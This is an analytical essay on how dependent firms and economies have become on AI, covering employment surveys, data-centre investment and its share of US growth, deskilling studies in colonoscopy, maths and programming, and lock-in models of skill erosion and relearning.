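Few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census survey of winter 2025–26, according to Tabarrok, 95.7% of firms said AI had not affected their total employment in the past six months, 2.3% said it had increased employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Most of these firms did not use AI, so these figures understate its effect on the firms that did. If all the reductions were at the roughly 18% of firms that used AI, about one in nine of them had cut staff because of it. But even the small percentages may be partly noise. Two years earlier, 5.4%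 of firms reported a change in employment due to AI, when only about 5% were using it.

PYMNTS reports that 26% of firms had cut staff, hours or contracts, or decided against a full-time hire, because of AI. Decisions not to hire were about four times as common as layoffs. At first, a decision not to hire is easier to reverse than a layoff, because the people who know the work are still there. Reversing it becomes harder as they leave or as the business takes on more work than they could handle without AI.

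Profits are a less reliable guide to dependence, because a company can come to rely on AI without earning more from it. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of large companies were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with several steps, but the share of respondents reporting any effect on profits was flat at 37%. The insurer could have lost as much on badly handled claims as it saved on salaries, leaving its profit unchanged, yet it still couldn't settle a claim without its model.

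### Where AI is hardest to remove

Averages across all firms can hide deep dependence on AI in a few kinds of work, and software development is the most likely example. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, cites data showing that use of Anthropic's Claude is concentrated in software development, technical writing and analytical work. In the Census survey, at least 92% of firms reported no effect on employment in every sector except information, which includes software publishers.

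Technology companies often quote the share of their code that AI writes, but this too measures use rather than dependence. Code keeps running without the tool that wrote it, and the loss comes later, when somebody has to repair or change it. If Anthropic lost AI after its eightfold rise in merged code, the same people would have to maintain far more software, much of which they would not know well. They could still write code by hand, so the company would probably slow down a great deal but not stop. A software firm that had stopped hiring junior programmers would have a harder time, and its difficulties would grow each year as experienced staff left.

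Dependence on AI for customer service seems to vary with the size of the business. PYMNTS lists customer service, marketing, bookkeeping and sales as the most common uses of AI in small firms. Small firms often pay outsiders for these services, so for now they could go back to outsiders. Large companies have been slower to use AI for customer service. In a November 2026 column in Mint, Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, complains that his own bank has yet to build a chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer without him demanding to speak to a person.

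Rajan expects this to change under commercial pressure. Anthropic has set up a joint venture called Ode, which places its engineers in non-technology companies to get those companies using AI. He argues that if a few banks get much better chatbots this way, the others will have to follow. Even a bank that had kept all its call-centre staff might then be unable to give up AI on its own, because its customers could move to a rival.

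In security too, a firm's choice about using AI depends on what others do. Computer security is among the most common business uses of AI, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), which summarises a report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A company that stopped using AI to defend its systems would still face attackers who used it, so it could end up less secure than before it adopted AI, even if its security staff had lost none of their skill.

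Small firms are also moving AI into more important work. In the Goldman Sachs survey, the share of AI users applying it to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share using it for marketing text fell from 74% to 65%. But only 18% of users said they had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

### The case that dependence is still shallow

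In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues describe AI adoption among US firms as "widespread but shallow", based on a survey of executives. Carollo, Crane and colleagues also find, in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, with only small effects so far on overall jobs and productivity. They think the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. Barclays analysts estimate that businesses spend just 5% of their IT budgets on AI, according to ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026).

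Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected small changes over the next three, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. The writer Richard Hanania argues that people who predicted very rapid improvement in AI have been right, which makes it more puzzling that the disruption they also predicted has not appeared.

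This is good evidence that the typical firm could stop using AI today without much trouble. It is weaker evidence about the near future, because productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment, as Soto and colleagues note. Dependence on AI could also come late and then grow quickly, if firms reorganise their work around it after a long period of light use. The effect of an average 0.7% cut in employment also depends on where the cuts fall. If they were spread thinly across all departments, nearly every firm would still have people who know the work, but if they fell mostly on customer service and junior programming, many firms could be left without a fallback in those two functions.

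### Growth from building data centres

The economy can also depend on AI through investment, whether or not anyone finds the AI useful. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $745 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other computing capacity, according to CNews' *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину». Отменено строительство 47 ЦОДов* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, estimates that the largest builders will spend around $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026).

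Economists disagree widely about how much of US growth comes from this spending. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, attributed almost all growth in early 2025 to data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, October 2025). Goldman Sachs later said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025. The dispute is mostly about imports, according to the Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces, and computer equipment, much of it from Asia, makes up about three-quarters of a data centre's cost. If all that equipment were imported, a $10 billion data centre would add only $2.5 billion to US GDP.

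Soto and colleagues subtract these imports. They estimate that AI-related investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about 35% of the total, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). If they had not deducted 0.45 points for imported computers and parts, the share would have been 56%. Capital Economics has a lower estimate of about 0.3 points for 2025. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo has a much higher one of 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

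Even a correct figure for AI investment's share of growth would not show how much growth the country would lose without that investment, since builders and lenders would use some of the money for something else. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, tried to allow for this with an economy-wide Federal Reserve model. In the simulation, the extra demand from data centres leads the central bank to raise interest rates, which reduces other investment such as housing. The buildout on its own makes GDP only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. Furman says this is the result of one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from AI. It is still a better guide to dependence than his 2025 calculation because it compares GDP with and without the investment.

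If companies' AI spending levelled off at $800 billion a year, data centres would still contribute to GDP but would no longer add to its growth. A fall in spending would reduce growth, and Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual drop would take about 0.1% off GDP growth. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Ten per cent of $800 billion is $80 billion, or about 0.26% of a $31 trillion economy, and if three-quarters of that would have gone on imports, the direct loss is about 0.06% of GDP.

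### Shares and debt

A fall in share prices could cause a larger loss than a fall in construction. People who own shares spend more when prices go up, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has almost doubled in three years. In Furman's simulation, adding the rise in AI-related shares doubles the effect on GDP to about 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth had stayed flat in 2026, US growth would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. A fall in share prices of around 7% between June and December would have been enough for this to happen.

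In November, candidates who had promised to slow data-centre construction did well in the midterm elections. According to Invesco's *What a slower AI buildout may mean for markets* (2026), the S&P 500 fell 4.4% two days after the vote, and an index of chip companies fell roughly 12%. Investors had begun to doubt how quickly companies would build data centres, although AI use had not fallen.

Furman thinks the AI boom could end without causing a recession. Sky News Arabia's *ماذا لو انفجرت فقاعة الذكاء الاصطناعي في أميركا؟*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, gives his view that a 30% fall in share valuations and a complete halt to data-centre construction would not by themselves cause one. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Capital Economics also expects a pullback to slow US growth without a recession, provided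 demand for AI services holds up. The firm considers Taiwan and South Korea more exposed because they supply the equipment.

Debt is the main reason these estimates could be too mild. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia, warns that losses on loans could reach $2 trillion if borrowing for data centres grows as he expects and the boom then collapses in about two years, though he does not forecast such a collapse. Lenders increasingly finance data centres through joint ventures, private credit funds and separate companies, which makes it hard to tell who would bear the losses. The US government would also enter a crisis with public debt above 100% of GDP, compared with about 35% before the 2008 financial crisis, so it might be less able to respond.

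The speed of the boom adds to the danger. In Asianet Newsable's *AI Boom Is Triggering ‘Dutch Disease’ In The US Economy* (2026), Slok calculates that AI investment is growing by about 0.85% of GDP a year, compared with 0.5% at the peak of the housing boom, and warns that it could shrink just as fast. Light use of AI makes such a fall more likely. The consultancy Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue to earn an adequate return on the investment already announced, but expects AI revenue from those data centres to reach at most $3.6 trillion. Society can reduce its dependence on AI more easily if firms can easily give it up, but investors can't rely on those firms as customers.

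### The data-centre slowdown of late 2026

It is not yet clear whether data center construction has slowed. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), based on satellite images, reports that US developers began work on 8.4 gigawatts of capacity between July and September, down 28% from the previous quarter's record. But October was the second-busiest month so far. Political opposition has grown more steadily. In nine states, which hold 41% of the country's planned capacity, the governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. CNews cites a count of at least 47 large projects delayed, cancelled or blocked in October.

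Most of the promised pauses would apply to projects that have not started. Developers already have 58 gigawatts under construction, about five times what they started in the record quarter, so spending could continue for some time after new approvals stopped. Share prices would react much sooner, as they did in November.

A slowdown in frontier development could cause the same losses without any law against building. AI companies buy much of their computing capacity to train new models and run experiments, and investors value these companies partly because they expect better models. If the companies agreed to develop more slowly, they would still need data centres to run existing models, but they would have less reason to build many more. The insurer could go on settling claims with its old model while shareholders, lenders and construction firms lost money.

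Rajan expects that if construction slows, investors will shift some of the scarce computing capacity from developing models to serving paying customers. AI would also cost more to use, which might make some firms reconsider replacing their staff.

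## Experiments on skill loss under AI assistance

A firm can keep all its staff and still come to depend on AI if they lose the ability to do the work unaided. Several research groups have tested whether this happens. Most found that people did worse without AI after using it, but very few checked whether the effect lasted.

### The measurements needed

To find out whether AI use causes lasting skill erosion, researchers need to measure unaided performance three times:

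1. before people start using AI
2. after they have used it for a while
3. again some time after they have stopped.

The drop from the first measurement to the second is the skill loss, and any rise from the second to the third is the recovery. A study also needs a comparison group that never uses AI, because people improve with practice and their work changes for other reasons. Most studies stop at the second measurement, so they can't distinguish a skill that comes back in a week from one that takes years to rebuild.

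Comparing people's work with AI to their work without it is not enough to show that AI has weakened their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot study in which students scored much higher on assignments they could do with AI than in supervised exams without it. The paper does not attribute the gap to AI, because exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes.

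Even a fair comparison of this kind would only measure how much the AI helps. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training, who gained technical abilities from AI and lost them when they no longer had it. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton. Losing an exoskeleton leaves its wearer no weaker than before, so their finding is not evidence of skill erosion.

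### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of skill erosion at work comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies in late 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after, when the doctors were using it on other days. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

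Several things besides AI could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, almost twice as many as in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

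In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors who were already deskilled. But the drop also suggests that something besides skill had changed. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would have lowered detection rates in that period both with and without AI.

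The study's five female doctors account for nearly two-thirds of the fall. Their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%. The fall was also largest in the clinics that started with the highest rates. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may have contributed.

If AI did cause the fall, it may have affected the doctors' attention more than their skill. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and attributed it partly to overreliance on AI. The paper suggests that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In discussing other explanations, it also argues that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They therefore seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma, and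 a lapse of attention is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) reported a Norwegian trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

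| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement is mostly because those with high detection rates did more of the colonoscopies in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

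The trial makes a large lasting loss unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. AI did not raise their detection rate, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose much skill. The inexperienced doctors' first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. They would normally have improved in that time, so an unchanged rate could hide some loss. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

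Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days. This is plausible, but the Norwegian trial can't confirm it, because its doctors did no unaided colonoscopies during the AI phase. Their skill may have dipped and recovered, or it may never have dipped. The Polish study measured unaided performance before and during the period of AI use, and the Norwegian trial measured it before and after. Combining them to show loss and recovery would mean assuming that different doctors, using different AI systems, responded in the same way.

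Two other studies found no harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite three years of data from Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced, though doctors could also have improved over that time for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed past records of only six doctors, reports that those who had AI during their initial training performed better colonoscopies afterwards.

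### Practising and learning with AI

Changes in workload and patients matter much less when an experiment assigns people to AI at random. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments online with 1,222 Americans. Everyone worked through a series of problems, and one group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem.

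| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no-AI group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this filter by asking the AI. In the second experiment, the filter was a short test that everyone took without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

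Even the smaller gap does not show that anyone lost a skill they already had. The no-AI group had just practised on 11 problems on their own, and most of the AI group had not. Ten or fifteen minutes is also a very short time for people to forget how to do fractions. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so anyone annoyed at losing the AI had little reason to keep trying. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts even for hours.

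The effect of AI on skill seems to depend on how people use it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the no-AI group. However, participants chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, 12 percentage points more than the no-AI group, although neither group had any help. They were presumably better at fractions or more determined, and the people who asked for hints may have been too. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but on only three easy problems.

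Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern among programmers. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives 17%) and had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

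The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. A software company that lost its AI would need people who can debug to maintain the code that AI had written.

Here too, some people used AI and still learned. Four programmers who left all the coding to the AI finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny and their members chose their own approach, but if the difference is real, the second group understood the library much better after working two and a half minutes longer.

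The programmers were learning something new, so the experiment shows a failure to gain a skill, which Ke and colleagues call "never-skilling" in their writing on medical education. For a society that wants to use less AI, this may be a worse problem than losing a skill. An insurer could ask retired claims assessors to return and refresh their skills, but people who had only ever worked with AI would need full training from someone who could still do the job without it.

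The best evidence that design can reduce the harm comes from a randomised experiment in secondary-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Liu and colleagues. Students who practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and a version designed to support learning reduced the harm but did not remove it. This comparison between versions is more convincing than the one between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, because the students did not choose their version. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial in which Barcaui (2025) found a lasting effect on undergraduates who had used AI for coursework. The trial is stronger evidence that effects last than tests given straight after AI use, but it measured how well students retained new material, not whether they lost older skills.

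### Skills that people may not need

Some skill loss is harmless as long as the tool stays available. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because programmers can easily fix syntax errors with an AI query or a web search. They also cite accountants, who moved on to bookkeeping and tax strategy once software did the raw calculations.

Liu and colleagues object that basic skills can be necessary for learning more advanced ones. A calculator can do fractions, but a student who never masters them will struggle with algebra. This is a good argument for keeping AI out of some lessons, but it applies less to an adult who learned algebra long ago.

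The harmless cases of skill loss are harmless only while people still have AI. They matter for reversibility because people may badly need the lost skills if AI is withdrawn.

### Programmers who did not want to work without AI

People may also refuse to work without AI even when they can. METR (2026) ran into this problem in a follow-up to its 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The programmers again chose which tasks to submit before they knew whether they could use AI.

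This time, AI seemed to save time. The returning programmers took 18% less time with it (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because more programmers than before declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI. It does not give a number. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Still, 57 programmers took part, so The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* overstates the problem when it claims that METR could not repeat the trial because programmers refused.

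Holding back the tasks that AI speeds up most makes it look less useful. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the programmer submits only the first eight, METR measures a fall from 80 hours to 72, a saving of 10%. The measured saving also shrinks if the programmers who benefit most from AI don't take part.

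The refusals are evidence that some programmers now find it hard to give up AI, but not that their skills have eroded. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Someone in that position can still do the work by hand, but would lose 18 hours. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some people may have refused because of the lower pay. Programmers can also misjudge how much time AI saves them, as they did in the first trial, so their reluctance is a poor measure of what they would lose without it.

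Shen and Tamkin encountered a similar reluctance to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers eventually switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An employer or school that bans AI without checking should probably expect some people to keep using it.

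### How quickly people relearn

None of these studies measured how long people take to regain a lost skill, although this may matter more for reducing dependence on AI than how much skill they lose. In the mathematical model from *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026), whether a population that relies on AI can return to independent work depends on how quickly people relearn, not on how quickly their skills erode.

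Research on older automation has also mostly documented skill loss. Lambiotte cites studies linking regular use of satellite navigation to a decline in spatial memory, even among expert drivers, and a study that found automated flight planning weakens the mental skills it replaces. These results make it more plausible that AI could erode skills, but they do not show how long drivers or pilots would need to regain theirs.

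Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. Half the doctors in such a trial would use AI for some months and then stop, while the other half did the reverse. If all of them also did some colonoscopies without AI throughout, researchers could measure both the loss of skill and the recovery.

The main difficulty is the number of colonoscopies. Under standard assumptions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 28% and 22%, researchers need about

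(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 0.06² ≈ 810

colonoscopies at each of the two points they compare. The 19 Polish doctors did about 265 a month before AI arrived, so tracking recovery month by month would take nearly 60 doctors working at that pace. Detecting a recovery that had got only halfway, from 22% to 25%, would take about 3,100 colonoscopies at each point.

Online experiments could provide a first answer much more cheaply. Liu and colleagues paid each participant in their second experiment $3.40 for about 15 minutes. Researchers could invite the same people back a day, a week and a month later to solve a few more problems without AI, which would show whether the effect fades. The results could distinguish a brief loss of motivation from a lasting effect, but they would not show how quickly a doctor recovers after years of using AI.

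## Models of when a population can stop using AI

Mathematical models can't provide the missing figure for how quickly people relearn skills, but they show how much a population's ability to stop using AI depends on it. Most of them treat the difficulty of stopping as a form of lock-in, which economists have debated since the 1980s, mainly using typewriter keyboards as the example.

### Lock-in and the typewriter keyboard

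Some technologies become more valuable as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where drivers can choose either side of the road. Once enough drivers choose one side, everyone else joins them, even if the other side would have been better, and paying a few drivers to switch back would not change the outcome.

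Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces a numerical version of the argument. People choose one at a time between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A, which is worth 10 to them plus 0.1 for every earlier user of A, while B is worth 8 plus 0.1 for every earlier user of B. The other half have the opposite preference. Everyone picks their favourite until one technology has more than 20 more users than the other. If A gains that lead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so B gains no more users. If people arrive in random order, one of the two technologies stops gaining users after about 21² = 441 choices on average.

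Arthur also showed that people can end up with the worse technology. Suppose everyone values technology A at 10 plus 0.1 per earlier user, and technology B at 4 plus 0.3 per earlier user. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After 90 choices A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had chosen it from the start. Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily get an economy out of such a position.

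The economic historian Paul David gave a famous real example in 1985, the QWERTY keyboard. Typing schools first taught touch-typing on it, so offices bought QWERTY machines, which gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY. David argued that this kept people from switching to the Dvorak keyboard, a supposedly faster design from the 1930s.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments favouring Dvorak were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. They also argued that the supplier of a much better rival technology could profit by selling it below cost until enough people had switched, and that keeping the old technology is efficient if switching would cost more than it gained. *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their case in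 *Reason*, accepts that the past influences the future but objects to the stronger claim that people get stuck with choices that no longer suit them. Liebowitz and Margolis said that nobody had demonstrated a case of inefficient lock-in that people could have fixed at a worthwhile cost. Puffert replies that people often can't tell in time which technology will turn out better.

For AI, the most relevant part of this debate is David's point that skills, like machinery, are an investment that people can't easily reverse. The technologies Arthur describes lock people in by becoming more valuable, but AI could do so even if it never improved, because people would become less able to work without it.

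### A model of skill loss and imitation

Lambiotte turns this idea into a model with four rules:

- A person working unaided earns s, their skill, which lies between 0 and 1.
- A person working with AI earns b, whatever their skill.
- Skill rises towards 1 with unaided practice and decays towards 0 with AI use.
- From time to time, each person looks at someone else at random. If the two work differently, the person switches with probability 1/2 + (β/2) × (the other's earnings − their own).

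The number β sets how much earnings affect people's choices, and Lambiotte uses 0.8. An AI user who earns 0.6 and meets an expert who earns 1 switches with probability 0.66. After switching, their earnings depend on their own eroded skill, not the expert's. They don't anticipate this, because people in the model copy others without working out what they would earn themselves.

The other important number is ρ, which compares how fast skills change with how fast people switch. In Lambiotte's illustration, people reconsider about once a week and skills adapt over about five weeks. If one person stops using AI while everyone else continues, and earnings have little effect on choices, that person starts using it again with probability one half each week, so the attempt lasts two weeks on average. Dividing those two weeks by the five weeks skills take to adapt gives ρ = 0.4.

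### Why leaving is harder than joining

If everyone is an expert working without AI, each earns 1. Someone who tries AI earns b, and others tend to copy them only if b is greater than 1.

A person who stops using AI in a population that depends on it starts with a skill of zero. After t weeks their skill is 1 − e^(−t/5), and the chance that they are still working unaided is e^(−t/2). Their average skill over the attempt is therefore

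∫ ½ e^(−t/2) × (1 − e^(−t/5)) dt = 2 / (2 + 5) ≈ 0.29,

which in general is ρ/(1 + ρ). If this average is higher than b, each person who stops using AI persuades more than one other to stop before giving up, and unaided work spreads through the population like an infection. If it is lower than b, the attempts die out.

So experts start using AI only if b rises above 1, but AI users stop only if b falls below 0.29. The 0.29 threshold assumes weak selection, meaning that earnings barely affect choices. At β = 0.8 the threshold is 0.32, because the least skilled people give up soonest, which raises the average skill of those who persist. Lambiotte checked this by simulating 20 unskilled people working unaided among 10,000 AI users. The chance that the rest of the population would join them fell to zero as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

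Without skill erosion, both thresholds would be 1. With it, a population keeps whichever way of working it already has when b is between 0.32 and 1. At b = 0.6, a population of experts ignores AI and earns 1, while a population of AI users keeps using it and earns 0.6. Skill erosion imposes a penalty on people who leave AI but not on those who adopt it, and the penalty grows the longer they use it.

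Liebowitz and Margolis's objection applies here. At b = 0.6, someone who gives up AI earns less than before for about four and a half weeks, then more, and makes up the loss by about the eleventh week. A worker who planned three months ahead, or an employer who paid for the retraining, could profit from giving up AI. People in the model don't, because most abandon the attempt after a week or two. Real people are more patient, so lock-in should be weaker than in the model for skills that come back in weeks. It is more of a danger for skills that take years. If skills adapted over five years instead of five weeks, breaking even would take about 11 years, and few employers would wait that long.

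### A temporary advantage with a lasting effect

Lambiotte also looks at what happens if AI is better than expert work only briefly, for example because prices are low for a time. In this version of the model, people choose how to work at random in one decision out of 50, so someone is always trying AI. This narrows the range in which both ways of working can persist to between 0.48 and 0.82.

Each simulated population started with the benefit b at 0.6 and most people working unaided. The benefit then rose temporarily to 1.2 before returning to 0.6. After 15 weeks at the higher level, none of the 20 simulated populations kept using AI. After 16 weeks, 30% did, and after 17 weeks, all did. About four months of very good or very cheap AI was therefore enough to keep people using it at a level of benefit that had previously left most of them working unaided. When people experimented less, in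 one decision out of 200, it took about 24 weeks because fewer people were using AI at the start.

"Stayed on AI" here means that more than half the population was still using it 400 weeks later. The lock-in is not permanent even in the model, because chance fluctuations would eventually end it in any finite population.

Adoption behaves similarly when the benefit of using AI, b, changes gradually. When Lambiotte raised and lowered b very slowly, adoption rose above one half when b reached 0.86, but didn't fall below one half until b had dropped to 0.45. Rajan expects AI to become more expensive if data-centre construction slows, which would reduce b. In this model, a moderate price rise would lead few people who had already lost their skills to stop using AI, even if the same price would have kept them from adopting it in the first place.

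### Relearning speed and erosion speed

The models so far assume that skills come back as fast as they fade. Lambiotte separates the two rates and finds that they affect different things. In the table, relearning stays at five weeks and only the speed of fading changes.

| Time over which skills erode | b below which AI users return | Share of AI users that tips the population into full use at b = 0.6 | Length of temporary advantage that locks people in |
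|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 0.32 | 71% | 21 weeks |
| 5 weeks | 0.32 | 59% | 16 weeks |
| 2.5 weeks | 0.32 | 48% | 13 weeks |

(The last column includes experimentation at one decision in 50, and the others have none.)

The return threshold depends on how quickly someone who stops using AI can become good enough for others to copy. Halving the relearning time to two and a half weeks raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed at which skill erodes has no effect on the threshold because, in a population that has used AI for long enough, everyone's skill has already reached zero.

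Whether a dependent population can go back therefore depends on how fast people relearn skills, while the rate at which skills erode determines how easily the population becomes dependent. Lambiotte concludes that training people who stop using AI should make return easier, but that AI tools that keep users mentally engaged would only delay dependence.

Longer attempts also help. If people reconsidered every five weeks instead of every week, a typical attempt would last ten weeks, and the weak-selection threshold would be 10/(10 + 5) ≈ 0.67. A population stuck at b = 0.6 would then go back on its own. An employer might get a similar effect by asking volunteers to work without AI for three months instead of two weeks.

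### Who still has the skill

Surveys of AI use and tests of average skill would not be enough to tell whether a population can return to unaided work. Suppose that in each of two populations, 70% of people use AI and average skill is 0.6, with everyone either fully skilled or unskilled. In the first, all the non-users and 43% of the AI users are skilled. In the second, 30% of the non-users and 73% of the AI users are skilled. With b at 0.6 and ρ at 0.4, Lambiotte's results imply that the first population usually goes back to unaided work and the second usually ends up with everyone using AI.

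This is because people copy what they can see. A skilled person who uses AI earns b like every other AI user, so nobody learns that they could earn more without AI. Their skill also fades while they use AI, and it helps only if they switch back before it is gone. In these simulations, skill held by a non-user influenced the outcome about three times as much as the same amount held by an AI user.

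By that ratio, two claims assessors who still settle claims by hand would contribute as much to an insurer's ability to return to working without AI as six equally good assessors who use its AI model every day. The exact ratio depends on the settings, and the AI users' skill counts for more when skills erode more slowly.

### When AI makes everyone's work alike

AI-assisted work may lose value as more people do it. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI improved individual short stories but made them more similar to one another. Their model, published a month before Lambiotte's, is much like his, except that it subtracts from AI users' earnings a penalty that rises with the number of users. The penalty makes it easier for a population to return to working without AI, because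 AI users earn less when many others use it too.

Frigerio and colleagues also show why models should track each person's skill. When they gave everyone the population's average skill, both ways of working could persist for any b between 0.33 and 0.92. When each person had their own skill, the range shrank to between 0.79 and 0.96, at a ρ of about 1. People who still work unaided stay in practice, so they remain better than average and worth copying even while average skill falls.

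If people rarely change how they work, the population splits into experts and people who can do little without AI, whereas frequent changes leave most people with middling skill. Average skill can be the same in both cases. Persistence in how people work makes it easier for a population to stop using AI, but it widens the skill gap in the meantime.

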